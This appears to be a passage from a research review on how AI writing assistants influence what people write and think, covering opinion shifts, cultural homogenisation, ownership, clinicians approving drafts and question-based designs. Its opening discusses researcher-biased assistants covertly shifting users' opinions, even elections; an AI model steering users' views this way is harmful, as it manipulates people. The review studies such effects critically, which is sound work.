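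Participants were online workers who wrote one short text for a fixed payment, so they had an incentive to finish quickly and little reason to care how the essay turned out. People writing to their own colleagues or voters might resist the suggestions more. But people use real assistants every day, and many small shifts in the same direction could add up. The experiments tested neither possibility. They did include questions on which many people have firm opinions, such as the death penalty, so the effect isn't limited to topics people have hardly considered.

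How long the shift lasts is unknown. The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing task, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the change in their experiment was probably temporary. Experiments with other methods show that such shifts can last for weeks:

- In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), conversations with a chatbot made people judge behaviour more strictly. Their average rating of how immoral it was rose from 3.2 to 4.4 straight after the conversation and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings in a control condition stayed at about 5.4. This comparison used a small sample.
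- In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), people wrote or debated from their own side of a political question or from the opposing side. Their opinions moved, and a smaller shift remained at a follow-up a median of four weeks later. Writing from the opposing side had more effect than writing from one's own.

Neither experiment used inline suggestions, but the second is closer to the self-persuasion explanation because people had to produce the arguments themselves. However, they knew they were arguing for the other side, whereas someone using a biased assistant thinks they are giving their own opinion.

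Naaman told Science News that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. For that to happen, the shift in opinion would have to last until polling day and change votes as well as survey answers. In the experiment with physicians, an irrelevant number changed their estimates of a patient's risk but not their choice of treatment, so a shift in stated opinion may not change behaviour.

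### Assistants without a deliberate bias

An ordinary assistant can change a text even when it doesn't promote an opinion. Harvard SEAS's *Predictive text systems change what we write* reports that predictive text makes people's writing more succinct. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes an experiment in which people wrote more positive reviews when the assistant leaned positive and more negative ones when it leaned negative. The researchers chose those leanings, but an ordinary assistant that favours cheerful phrases could affect the tone of an email similarly.

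The most detailed evidence on ordinary suggestions concerns culture. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the US. Each wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, and others had inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. Although the researchers didn't tell the model to favour any culture, its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the favourite food and Christmas for the festival.

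| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts (maximum 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a classifier identified the writer's country, all four tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Average time per text, Indian writers | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per text, American writers | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |

The drop in the classifier's accuracy is most striking for emails, because a request for leave contains no festivals or national dishes that would reveal the writer's nationality. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for about 55% of the emails written with AI, so the classifier's 60% was only slightly better. However, it had few emails to learn from, and the exact figure is uncertain.

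Suggestions made Indian participants' texts more like those Americans wrote without suggestions, by 0.22 standard deviations. The corresponding shift in American participants' texts toward those Indians wrote without suggestions was only 0.12. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the change, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

The AI's suggestions changed how Indian participants described Indian subjects more than which subjects they chose. About 14% of those with the AI wrote about Christmas, compared with 12.5% of those without it. One person writing alone about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another, writing with the AI, called it a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations. An essay about biryani written alone described the regional style in which the writer cooks it and what they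 serve with it, while one written with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices". The descriptions written with the AI aren't wrong, but they lack details that would show familiarity with India.

There are two reasons to treat the similarity scores with caution. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that the measure responds to how long texts are. That probably matters little here, because the groups wrote texts of similar length. A bigger problem is that the scores include the accepted suggestions, which made up about 53% of the Indian participants' texts and 42% of the Americans'. Two people who let the same model write half their text will sound alike, even if the sentences they typed themselves haven't changed. The results therefore show that readers would see more uniform writing, but not that the writers had picked up a Western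 style.

The suggestions saved Indian participants about 35% of their time and Americans about 30%. These savings were much larger than in the social media experiment, perhaps because short phrases take less time to judge than sentences that make an argument. But Indian participants gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted, and they had to modify suggestions in slightly more of their texts.

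Convergence also depends on the model. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which writing with a model trained to follow instructions made different people's argumentative essays more alike. *When Stereotypes GTG* adds that the size of this effect depended on how varied the model's suggestions were. A developer could therefore reduce convergence by making suggestions more varied.

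Another approach is to tell people about the assistant's values. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 people in India and the US do similar writing tasks with suggestions from GPT-4o. Before writing, some saw a chart of how the AI had answered 15 questions about values, such as the importance of work, family and religion. AI suggestions made up 24% of the text written by people who saw the chart, compared with 36% for those who didn't. The essays by people who saw the chart were also less alike and contained more personal details, such as a family tradition of an elf delivering Christmas pyjamas.

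The result is fragile, because two other groups, who answered the questions about values themselves before seeing the AI's answers, did not have a significantly lower share of AI text than people who saw no chart. Their essays were, if anything, more alike. The suggestions were mostly neutral on the values in the chart, so the chart may have worked by making people warier of the assistant in general rather than by helping them recognise slanted text.

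Gao and colleagues measured how much AI text people used, not whether the suggestions changed their opinions. In the experiment on standardised testing, even people who accepted no suggestions moved towards the AI's view. A company that sees acceptance rates fall after adding a notice would therefore also have to measure users' opinions to find out whether its assistant has less influence on what they think.

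## Choosing between phrases, outlines and complete drafts

Someone who accepts the suggested phrase "it looks great" in the budget email still has to bring up the costs and decide how strongly to object. An outline (thanks, praise, one question, next steps) lets them choose every word, but it puts praise before the question and allows only one question. With a complete draft, they only have to find faults. Omissions are hard to find because a polished reply that never mentions the budget has no sentence about it to correct.

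### Measuring how close a text is to the AI's

In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) tested a complete answer and an outline. Their 47 participants read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years", in which Bob, a wanted man, travels a thousand miles to keep an appointment with his old friend Jimmy, who is now a policeman. One task was to judge whether Bob was wise to wait for his friend, and the other was to retell the final scene from Jimmy's point of view.

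Each participant had AI help with one of the two tasks. For the judgement, the AI supplied a full paragraph that answered the question. For the retelling, it supplied five headings, from Jimmy's emotions on arriving to his lasting feelings, and a sentence about what to focus on. The researchers then scored how close each text came to the AI's suggestion in four ways:

- *Word overlap* is the number of different words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either.
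- *Structure* compares the words in each text together with their parts of speech.
- *Sentiment by aspect* compares whether the texts are positive, negative or neutral about the same things, such as Bob's loyalty.
- *Meaning* compares lists of numbers that a language model produces for each text, which are more alike when the texts mean similar things.

People writing about the same story will use some of the same words anyway, so the researchers also scored the texts written without AI against the suggestion, which those writers had not seen.

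Two texts can share a structure without sharing any words. For example, "Although loyalty is admirable, his hope misled him" and "While duty seems cruel, its logic protected them" each contain a concession followed by a contrasting claim, with the parts of speech in the same order. Someone who had picked up the AI's way of building an argument might write the second sentence after reading the first. Welzel and Vincent's structure measure would not detect this similarity, because it counts a match only when the same word appears as the same part of speech. Conversely, changing only "loyalty" to "duty" in the first sentence changes what is being praised but leaves a word overlap of 7/9, or 0.78.

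| Closeness to the AI's text | Judgement, no AI | Judgement, full answer | Retelling, no AI | Retelling, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.104 | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Structure | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Sentiment by aspect | 0.070 | 0.147 | 0.011 | 0.036 |
| Meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.643 |

The full answer significantly raised every score except meaning, while the outline significantly raised only sentiment. With both tasks combined, the effect on meaning was 0.26 standard deviations, almost as large as the 0.29 for word overlap, which just reached significance. The results therefore don't show that people borrowed the AI's words but kept their own ideas.

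The outline seems to have influenced people less, but the experiment can't show that, because the task changed along with the form of help. Retelling a scene may leave more room for a writer's own words. The measures also work poorly for outlines, since a story will never look much like five headings, even if it follows them in order. About equal numbers of people saw the outline and the full answer, but 22 said they had used the outline and only 15 said they had used the full answer. A better test would check whether the stories covered the AI's five points in the AI's order.

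Neither form of help saved time. With AI, people took about three minutes longer on the judgement and nearly five minutes longer on the retelling, though these differences could be due to chance. Welzel and Vincent also built an editor that shows similarity scores as people write, but the scores don't measure whether an idea was worth borrowing.

### Help with planning, drafting or revising

Gero, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Planning to Revision*, had 253 people write short argumentative essays. One group had no AI, and each of the others had AI help at one stage, either planning, drafting or revising. People in the drafting group wrote their own outline, and the AI turned it into a complete essay for them to edit.

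*From Planning to Revision* found that AI help with planning, drafting or revising reduced writers' sense of ownership of their essays. Planning help reduced it least and drafting help most, by 1.65 points on the study's rating scale. But the AI-drafted essays also scored much higher than the rest, averaging 7.27 out of 9, compared with 5.69 for essays written without AI. Help with planning or revising barely raised the average, to 5.85 and 5.79.

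In Gero and colleagues' study, people in the drafting group credited the AI with 57% of the text and 27% of the ideas, even though they wrote the outline themselves. An outline leaves a lot undecided. If one of its points is "the budget is too small", the AI has to supply a reason, perhaps that suppliers have raised their prices. The writer may keep this plausible reason instead of working out their own. The 27% is a rough figure, because participants had trouble separating ideas from wording. Still, drafts built from the writer's outline added significantly more AI ideas than planning help did, partly because people often ignored the planning suggestions. Asking users for an outline first therefore doesn't ensure that the draft will make their argument.

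Editing also removed little of the AI's wording. According to *Write the bad first draft yourself*, a training module that discusses the experiment, about nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences survived, even though people changed the AI's drafts more than others changed their own prose.

The experiment measured ownership with a single question, about an essay that had no consequences for the writer. A weaker sense of ownership may also be accurate, since someone who credits an AI with more than half the text has good reason to feel less like its author. It is more worrying when people wrongly feel that a text is theirs. The training module describes an experiment by Baumler and colleagues in which 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts, such as vows and apologies, to sound more like themselves. The edited drafts stayed much closer to the AI's style than to the participants' own,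 but participants thought the drafts sounded just as much like them as their unaided writing did.

People seem to feel more ownership of a text when they write first than when they edit the AI's draft. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues with 269 professionals, described in the same module, those who wrote a draft and then had the AI refine it felt about as much ownership as those who worked without AI. Those who copied the AI's text felt much less. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI tool for people who give mental health support online, one participant felt they were mostly editing the AI's work and would have preferred it to refine theirs.

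Limiting the amount of help might work too. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) gave eight students unlimited use of a chatbot for an essay and limited another eight to three short replies. Five of the eight with limited access would have submitted the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. The groups were tiny, and the limited chatbot also had instructions to give only general guidance, so the cap may not explain the difference.

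### Coaching and personal style

*Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) tested whether changing how an AI presents itself or how it writes could preserve writers' ownership of their text. Each of the 176 participants wrote three professional documents: an email without AI, a project proposal with generic AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a style and tone coach. In both AI tasks, participants had to request each suggestion, which was at most a sentence long. Half the participants also supplied a sample of their own writing, and the AI imitated its style.

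| Measure | Generic suggestions, compared with no AI | Coach, compared with no AI | Personal style, compared with standard style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership (7-point scale) | −1.03 | −0.85 | +0.43 |
| Mental workload (7-point scale) | −0.88 | −0.91 | +0.05 |
| Quality (7-point scale) | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Share of text from the AI | +31 points | +28 points | +5 points |

Calling the AI a coach did little to increase people's sense of ownership. The comparisons with unassisted writing are also uncertain, because each kind of help was used for a different kind of document, and people may feel differently about a cover letter than about an email, regardless of who writes them.

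The evidence on personal style is stronger because the researchers assigned it at random. Suggestions in the writer's own style restored a little under half of the lost sense of ownership. But people who got these suggestions also accepted more of them, so they felt more ownership of documents that contained more AI text. That may please users, but it could also make the AI's influence harder for them to notice.

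### Doctors who answer patients from AI drafts

Doctors are responsible for the advice in the AI-drafted replies they send, so they have more reason to check them than the writers in these experiments, who had little to lose from a bad essay. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) studied nine eye surgeons in India as they answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon typed an answer from scratch, another could edit a draft by GPT-4o, and a third could tell the AI what to change in its draft. Other surgeons in the study then rated the answers without being told how they had been produced.

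| | Typed from scratch | Edited the draft | Told the AI what to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts changed, of 144 | – | 34 | 51 |
| Average time per answer | 52.0 seconds | 27.9 seconds | 46.4 seconds |
| Average time when the surgeon changed the draft | – | 50.2 seconds | 85.3 seconds |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

The surgeons who could edit the drafts left 76% of them unchanged, and all the time saved came from those. Editing a draft took about as long as typing an answer. Giving the AI instructions was slower than either, partly because surgeons often needed several attempts.

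Leaving so many drafts unedited may have been reasonable. Raters found the AI-assisted answers more accurate and complete than the typed ones, which averaged only about 15 words, and less often rated them harmful. The researchers did not plant any errors, so the editing rate doesn't show how many mistakes the surgeons missed. The surgeons did catch some serious mistakes, including a draft that said no needle goes into the eye during the operation and another that gave the fasting time as six hours when two would be enough.

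But the surgeons also approved advice they would not have given. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed accepted criticisms of social media by the same lenient test. A hospital might welcome the resulting uniformity, and one surgeon pointed out that it would want every doctor to give the same answer about follow-up visits. But the patient will assume the advice is what their own surgeon recommends.

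Clinicians in real hospitals seem more likely to change drafts or not use them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real-world pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them. The surgeons' questions were general, such as whether to rest after surgery, whereas a real message often depends on the patient's history. In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real messages. The AI drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The researchers estimated the editing required by comparing the drafts with what doctors would write, which may overstate how much doctors would change.

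Time savings have also been inconsistent. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians at one hospital used the draft as a template for 58% of messages. They wrote faster when they used it, but they spent longer reading before they started, so they saved little or no time overall. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, emergency clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per clinical note with AI, but those who worked both with and without it spent about as long editing either way.

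### Errors of omission

Omissions in a draft are harder to find than false claims, because the reviewer has no text to check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this argument about legal drafting. A lawyer can discover that a cited case doesn't exist by looking it up, but has to redo the research to discover that the AI missed a binding decision. The paper concludes that reviewing the draft can't fulfil the lawyer's duty, even in principle. It doesn't test this with an experiment, and the conclusion is somewhat too strong, because an experienced lawyer may notice that a well-known case is missing. But the lawyer has to know the case already, however carefully they read the draft.

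Medical studies suggest that reviewers catch errors in a text more easily than omissions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many such errors, like a misheard drug name, are visible in the text. In *CARE* (2026), researchers asked three clinicians to compare AI summaries with the original documents and mark important information that was missing. Working unaided, the clinicians found only 50.4% of the omissions. A busy clinician who hasn't been told to look for omissions would probably find fewer.

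*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined 1,570 drafts from a real health system, of which clinicians used 132. The drafts they used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 in those they discarded, so the clinicians were good at rejecting bad drafts. Incomplete answers and wrong names were less common in the drafts they used, but some subtler failures, such as not telling a patient to seek more urgent care, were slightly more common. That fits the idea that clinicians miss omissions, but the differences were about one percentage point or less, which is one or two errors at most. An AI labelled the errors, and its labels exactly matched a physician's for only half of the test messages.

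People who write without AI also leave things out. The surgeons in Sharma and colleagues' study worried about forgetting something when they typed from scratch, and raters found their typed answers less complete than the AI-assisted ones. An evaluator should therefore compare what people miss when they review an AI draft with what they would have left out writing on their own.

### The case for drafts

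For many texts, a complete draft is the most useful thing an assistant can offer. *Write the bad first draft yourself* argues for writing first but cites strong evidence on the other side, a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang with 453 professionals. Access to a chat assistant cut the time they took by 40% and raised the graded quality of their work by 18%. Clinicians may have saved less time because they have to check each reply against a patient's record.

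The assistant also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers. This matters to people who have dyslexia or are writing in a second language, who may know exactly what to tell a landlord about a broken boiler but need an hour to write it. A draft saves them most of that hour, and they can easily check its dates and the repair it requests. They may be less able to judge its tone, so a plain draft would serve them better than an elaborate one.

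A complete draft is less suitable for the email about the budget. The writer has doubts but hasn't worked out how serious they are, and so has nothing definite to compare the draft with.

### Signs that people approve drafts without reading them

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that a low editing rate can mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is checking them. A company needs an independent check of the drafts to tell which. If clinicians change 5% of their notes and an audit finds that 28% contain an error they should have corrected, they are signing many faulty notes.

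The result depends heavily on what the audit counts as an error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined three AI scribes, programs that write clinical notes from recorded consultations, and found verified failures in 28% to 97% of the sampled notes, depending on the standard. Almost any reviewer would look negligent by the harshest standard, so the audit should count only faults that the company expects its staff to correct.

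Approval times are easier to collect. Sharma and colleagues' averages imply that surgeons spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged:

(144 × 27.9 − 34 × 50.2) / 110 ≈ 21 seconds

A draft of 350 characters has about 60 words and would take around 15 seconds to read at four words per second. On average, the surgeons had time to read the draft but not much time to think about it. At that speed, a 300-word letter takes about 75 seconds to read, so someone who approves it after ten seconds can't have read it all. A long approval time doesn't prove that someone read the draft, because they may have left the window open while doing something else.

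Edits can also show how carefully people review drafts. If people change only the greeting and opening lines, they may not be reading to the end. If they edit bad drafts no more often than good ones, they probably aren't judging the content. A message sent with the wrong patient's name is strong evidence that nobody read it, though a correct name shows only that someone may have glanced at the top.

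Asking people how much they check is less reliable. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals, respondents reported verifying an average of 70% of AI-drafted content, and those who trusted the AI more checked less thoroughly. The more trusting respondents may have been careless, or they may have focused on the passages most likely to be wrong.

None of these signs would have identified the surgeon who let "one week" stand, because that surgeon had read the draft and knew its advice differed from their own. To find such cases, a hospital would have to ask its surgeons what they tell patients in person and compare their answers with the messages they approve.

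## Using questions instead of suggestions in writing and idea work

An assistant that only asks questions leaves every idea and sentence to the writer. In the largest test of this approach, people who answered an AI's questions had better ideas than people working alone, and felt more ownership of them than people whose ideas the AI rewrote. However, the rewritten ideas scored at least as well and took much less effort. The AI's questions also came with facts and analogies, which may explain some of the improvement.

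### Five ways to develop an idea

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, analysed the ideas of 486 people in the UK, who had to think of new uses for parts of a car, such as its cameras, sensors, lights or speakers. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of five conditions, four of which used GPT-4.1:

- *No AI.* The participant wrote an idea and refined it alone.
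- *Ordinary chatbot.* The participant could chat freely with the AI, which had no special instructions, and could copy its ideas.
- *Rewriting.* The participant typed an idea of at most ten words. The AI returned a more original, useful and detailed version of up to 40 words, which the participant could edit before submitting.
- *Suggestions.* The participant wrote an idea, and the AI offered three more original variations on it, each 40 to 60 words long. The participant revised the idea, received three more suggestions for making it useful, and revised it again.
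- *Questions.* The participant wrote an idea. The AI gave a fact about a car part and asked how it could inspire a new version. After the participant answered, the AI described something similar from another field and asked the same question. It then listed the ideas so far and asked the participant to choose the most unique and creative one. Finally, it asked about the chosen idea, one question at a time, for instance who would use it or what problem it would solve.

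One passage in the paper describes the AI as generating the alternative ideas in the questions condition, but the published prompts ask the participant to come up with them.

### Quality, diversity, ownership and effort

Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the originality and usefulness of every idea from 1 to 7, and the average was its quality score. To measure diversity, the researchers used a language model to calculate how far each idea's meaning lay from the average of the other ideas in its group. Participants rated their sense of ownership and how much mental work the task took.

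| Condition | Quality (1–7) | Diversity | Ownership (1–7) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57.4 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50.0 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58.3 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60.0 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 40.9 |

Compared with working without AI, questions raised quality by 0.36 standard deviations and rewriting raised it by 0.55. The gains from suggestions (0.13) and the ordinary chatbot (0.02) could be due to chance. These results don't establish that questions work better than suggestions, because Maier and colleagues compared each only with working without AI. The difference between the two averages, about a quarter of a standard deviation, could also be due to chance in groups of about 95 people.

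Ideas in the questions condition were 0.76 standard deviations more diverse than rewritten ones. Between each person's first idea and their last, rewriting and suggestions moved people towards the typical idea in their group, while questions moved them away from it. But diversity isn't always useful, since an idea that has nothing to do with cars would also score well for it. People with the ordinary chatbot had ideas just as diverse as those in the questions condition, and Maier and colleagues suggest that this was partly because some of them ignored the constraints of the task.

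People who answered questions felt more ownership than people who used rewriting (by 0.57 standard deviations) or the ordinary chatbot (by 0.60). They still felt less ownership than people who worked alone, by about a third of a standard deviation, even though they had come up with the alternatives themselves.

Answering questions also took more mental effort than having the AI rewrite the text, by 0.86 standard deviations. But the workload score for questions was less than three points higher than for working alone, so the difference comes mostly from the effort that AI rewriting saves.

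On these figures, a company that wants one good idea from one employee should let the AI rewrite it. The case for questions is stronger when the company is collecting ideas from hundreds of employees, because many of the rewritten ideas would resemble each other.

### What people added to the AI's contributions

The researchers coded how people arrived at 80 of the final ideas, 20 from each AI condition. In the rewriting condition, 90% of people accepted the AI's version without elaborating. With suggestions, 25% added nothing and 55% added only minor details, which the AI had already proposed. With questions, 60% developed their idea substantially and 40% went further and added something new. One person first proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the AI mentioned that the cameras work in low light and infrared, they changed the idea to detecting threats and improving personal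 security.

Like the finding that surgeons left most AI drafts unchanged, the 90% figure isn't evidence of over-reliance, because the rewritten ideas scored highest and the researchers didn't deliberately include any bad ones.

The coding also favours questions. Someone who receives a finished idea can submit it unchanged, but someone who receives a question has to write something. The coders counted elaboration as substantial if the person added details that the AI hadn't supplied, and almost any answer to "Who would use this?" does that. The results show that questions got people to contribute more, but not that people thought more critically, which nobody measured directly. High workload ratings don't show it either, since people can find a task demanding and still reason badly. Maier and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether questions protect critical thinking.

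Deeper elaboration correlated with greater diversity (r = 0.28), but not significantly with quality or ownership.

### A second task changes part of the result

In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for university students that would sell for less than £40. Every group could use up to 15 words for the first idea, so the rewriting group no longer had a special limit. The researchers also added an iterative form of rewriting. The AI offered three complete ideas based on the participant's own, the participant picked and refined one, and the AI then offered two more versions to choose from. This time 320 students rated the ideas.

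The table gives differences measured in standard deviations. "Rewriting" means the original version with a single rewrite. Differences in brackets could be due to chance.

| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, questions against no AI | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Quality, rewriting against no AI | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Quality, suggestions against no AI | (0.13) | (0.04) |
| Diversity, questions against rewriting | 0.76 | 0.39 |
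| Diversity, suggestions against rewriting | (0.27) | 1.04 |
| Diversity, questions against ordinary chatbot | (0.00) | −0.48 |

In Maier and colleagues' second experiment, questions and rewriting again improved quality and suggestions again didn't. The findings on diversity changed considerably, although the researchers write that all their key findings replicated. Ideas were now about 0.65 standard deviations more diverse with suggestions than with questions. Questions no longer produced significantly more diverse ideas than iterative rewriting, and they produced less diverse ideas than the ordinary chatbot.

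The researchers think suggestions may have worked differently because inventing a product makes people look for a real need, so they treat the AI's ideas as inspiration. They didn't test this explanation, so a designer can't yet assume that suggestions will narrow a group's ideas or that questions will broaden them.

People again felt more ownership with questions than with either form of rewriting. The gap was 0.49 standard deviations for one form and 1.33 for the other, but the two figures are swapped between two of the paper's tables, so it is unclear which form had the larger gap.

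The new condition also allows a comparison that the paper doesn't dwell on. In both the suggestions condition and iterative rewriting, people saw three ideas of 40 to 60 words. With suggestions, they had to work the ideas into their own text, while with iterative rewriting they could use one unchanged. Iterative rewriting raised quality by 0.39 standard deviations over no AI, and suggestions barely raised it. But ideas were 0.79 standard deviations more diverse with suggestions. Having people do the writing themselves seems to have preserved variety but lost most of the quality gain, even though they weren't asked any questions.

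Products with higher quality ratings weren't always more appealing. Student raters scored how likely they would be to buy each product on a scale from 1 to 7. Ideas from the questions condition averaged 2.51, iterative rewrites 2.50, ideas people developed alone without AI 2.34, single rewrites 2.24, and suggestions 2.20. The paper's discussion credits the single rewrite with higher purchase intent, but its average was lower than the average without AI.

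### Whether the questions made the difference

The questions condition differed from the others in several ways besides asking questions. The AI also supplied technical facts and analogies, which may have been what helped. The person with the car cameras needed to know about infrared to think of detecting threats, and might have had the same idea after reading about infrared without being asked a question. Testing this would take two more groups, one given the facts and analogies without questions and one given questions without facts or analogies.

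The prompts may also have caused part of the difference in diversity. Under them, the AI had to make its suggestions similar to the participant's idea, while in the questions condition it had to bring in an analogy from elsewhere. It also asked people there to pick their "most unique and creative" option, which alone could favour unusual ideas.

The ten-word limit in the first experiment can't fully explain why people felt less ownership of rewritten ideas. It left the AI to do most of the work in the rewriting condition, which would lower people's sense of ownership and make the final ideas more like the AI's. But people still felt less ownership of rewritten ideas in the second experiment, where everyone had the same limit.

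The number of rounds may matter more. A single rewrite takes one round, while the questions condition had several. When the rewriting also had several rounds, its disadvantage in diversity shrank from 0.39 standard deviations to 0.14. Some of the apparent benefit of questions may therefore come from making people return to an idea more than once, which other forms of help can also do.

The two experiments support combining facts, analogies, several alternatives and follow-up questions. Maier and colleagues didn't test replacing a suggestion box with just the question "Have you considered other options?"

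### Questions in personal writing

In personal writing, finding the words is often part of the purpose, so questions should have an advantage over suggestions. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) compared questions with inline suggestions among 401 people who spent at least 15 minutes writing about gratitude. About half wrote a letter to someone they appreciated, and the others reflected on the good things in their lives.

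In the inline version, the AI suggested a continuation whenever the writer paused for about a second. After "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", it suggested "thank you for always being there for me." Writers could also ask for advice in a side panel. In the other version, the AI only asked questions, such as how a friendship had affected a hobby the friends shared. These questions appeared in the side panel on request or after 20 seconds without typing.

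People found inline suggestions easier and more pleasant to use than questions. Their mood also improved slightly with inline suggestions, by about 0.8 to 1.6 points on a scale from −24 to 24 that measures the balance of positive over negative feelings. It didn't improve with questions. Life satisfaction and gratitude rose by similar amounts with both.

The evidence on ownership is mixed. When people used a slider to divide ownership between themselves and the AI, those given questions claimed a larger share than those given suggestions, but the type of help explained only about 2% of the variation. The two groups didn't differ significantly on a separate ownership questionnaire, and they gave similar answers about who had controlled and led the writing. The differences may be small partly because people accepted few of the inline suggestions, on average 12% in letters and 18% in reflections.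 People who accepted more suggestions claimed less ownership of the text.

The participants' comments fit the idea that questions encourage reflection. Twelve per cent of those who were given questions said the AI had made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of those who were given inline suggestions. But the questions didn't lead people to reveal more about themselves, according to an AI that rated the texts. The ratings left little room for a difference to show, because the average scores for feelings and personal information were already between 2.6 and 3 on a three-point scale.

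Among people given questions, 6% said the AI had broken their train of thought, compared with 13% of those given inline suggestions. But one person said that pausing to read a question triggered another one. About 15% of the questions group said they didn't need the help or barely used it, and 16% reported that the assistant was offline, showed errors or never appeared.

Bui and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions differed in timing and presentation as well as content. A question that appears in a side panel after 20 seconds is much easier to miss than grey text that appears at the cursor after one second. Designers therefore can't infer from the results how people would respond to a question at the cursor. The study also had no group writing without AI help, so it can't show whether either version was better than no help.

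### Questions that lead back to AI text

Asking writers questions keeps them doing the writing themselves only if they have no easier way to answer. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave 16 employees of a large software company an editor to use for a week. Each person set up AI "partners" with particular roles, such as finding evidence or challenging an argument, and chose when each partner should step in. When a partner had a response, a small tag appeared beside the text. Clicking it opened a short acknowledgement of what the writer was doing, followed by a question. The writer could think about the question, discuss it with the AI or press a button to have the AI write the text.

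Over 66 writing sessions, the editor displayed 1,100 of these tags:

| What the writer did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the tag | 641 | 58% |
| Opened the question without asking the AI to write | 215 | 20% |
| Had the AI write or revise text | 244 | 22% |

More than half of the 459 questions that people opened ended with the AI writing text, and people kept 84% of it. Some participants used the writing button when they knew what they wanted to say but couldn't find the words, so this isn't necessarily a failure. They were more reluctant to use it with partners meant to provoke reflection, such as one that looked for bias. Several worried that a writing button on every question would encourage over-reliance, and one thought that people would "maybe always click it".

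Many ignored tags were also a sign that the AI had misread the situation. Writers ignored 64% of the tags that appeared after a pause, compared with 35% of those that appeared after they selected text. A pause may mean that a writer is stuck, but it may equally mean they are working out the next sentence, in which case it is best to offer no help.

Participants generally liked questions because they felt free to disagree with them. But one pointed out that questions are of little use for "unknown unknowns". If a writer has missed a point because they know nothing about it, asking what they missed won't help, and the AI has to tell them. Participants in this position often asked the AI for examples.

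Some of the questions contained suggestions. When a writer mentioned the training habits of elite tennis players, the AI asked how they might introduce an anecdote, such as Rafael Nadal's drills or Roger Federer's recovery routines. The writer still had to write the sentence, but the AI had already suggested which players to use. The wording of such a question can anchor the answer, as with the question about whether a repair will take more than two hours.

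Participants rated the help 8.1 out of 10 on average. However, Zhang and colleagues built the editor to explore a design and had no comparison group, so the ratings can't show that questions worked better than direct advice. The participants also regularly used AI for writing, so they may have been unusually comfortable with it.

### Questions about essays

Argumentative essays are a better test of whether questions improve reasoning, because a reader can check whether the claims have support. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots in a study with 65 secondary-school students. One, MAIKE, analyses a student's essay for weak arguments, drafts eight questions about them and selects one to start with. Its "Think" mode asks follow-up questions about the student's reasoning, and its "Write" mode helps the student plan a revision without supplying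 any wording. The control group used a general educational chatbot with the same language model, interface and two modes.

About 40% of the students improved their essay scores. The clearest reported difference was that 56% of MAIKE users' dialogue concerned ideas, compared with 44% in the control group. Scores also tended to rise more when students went from discussing an idea to revising the essay. Revising after a discussion may help, or the more motivated students may have done both. The sample is too small to tell which, and Favero and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory.

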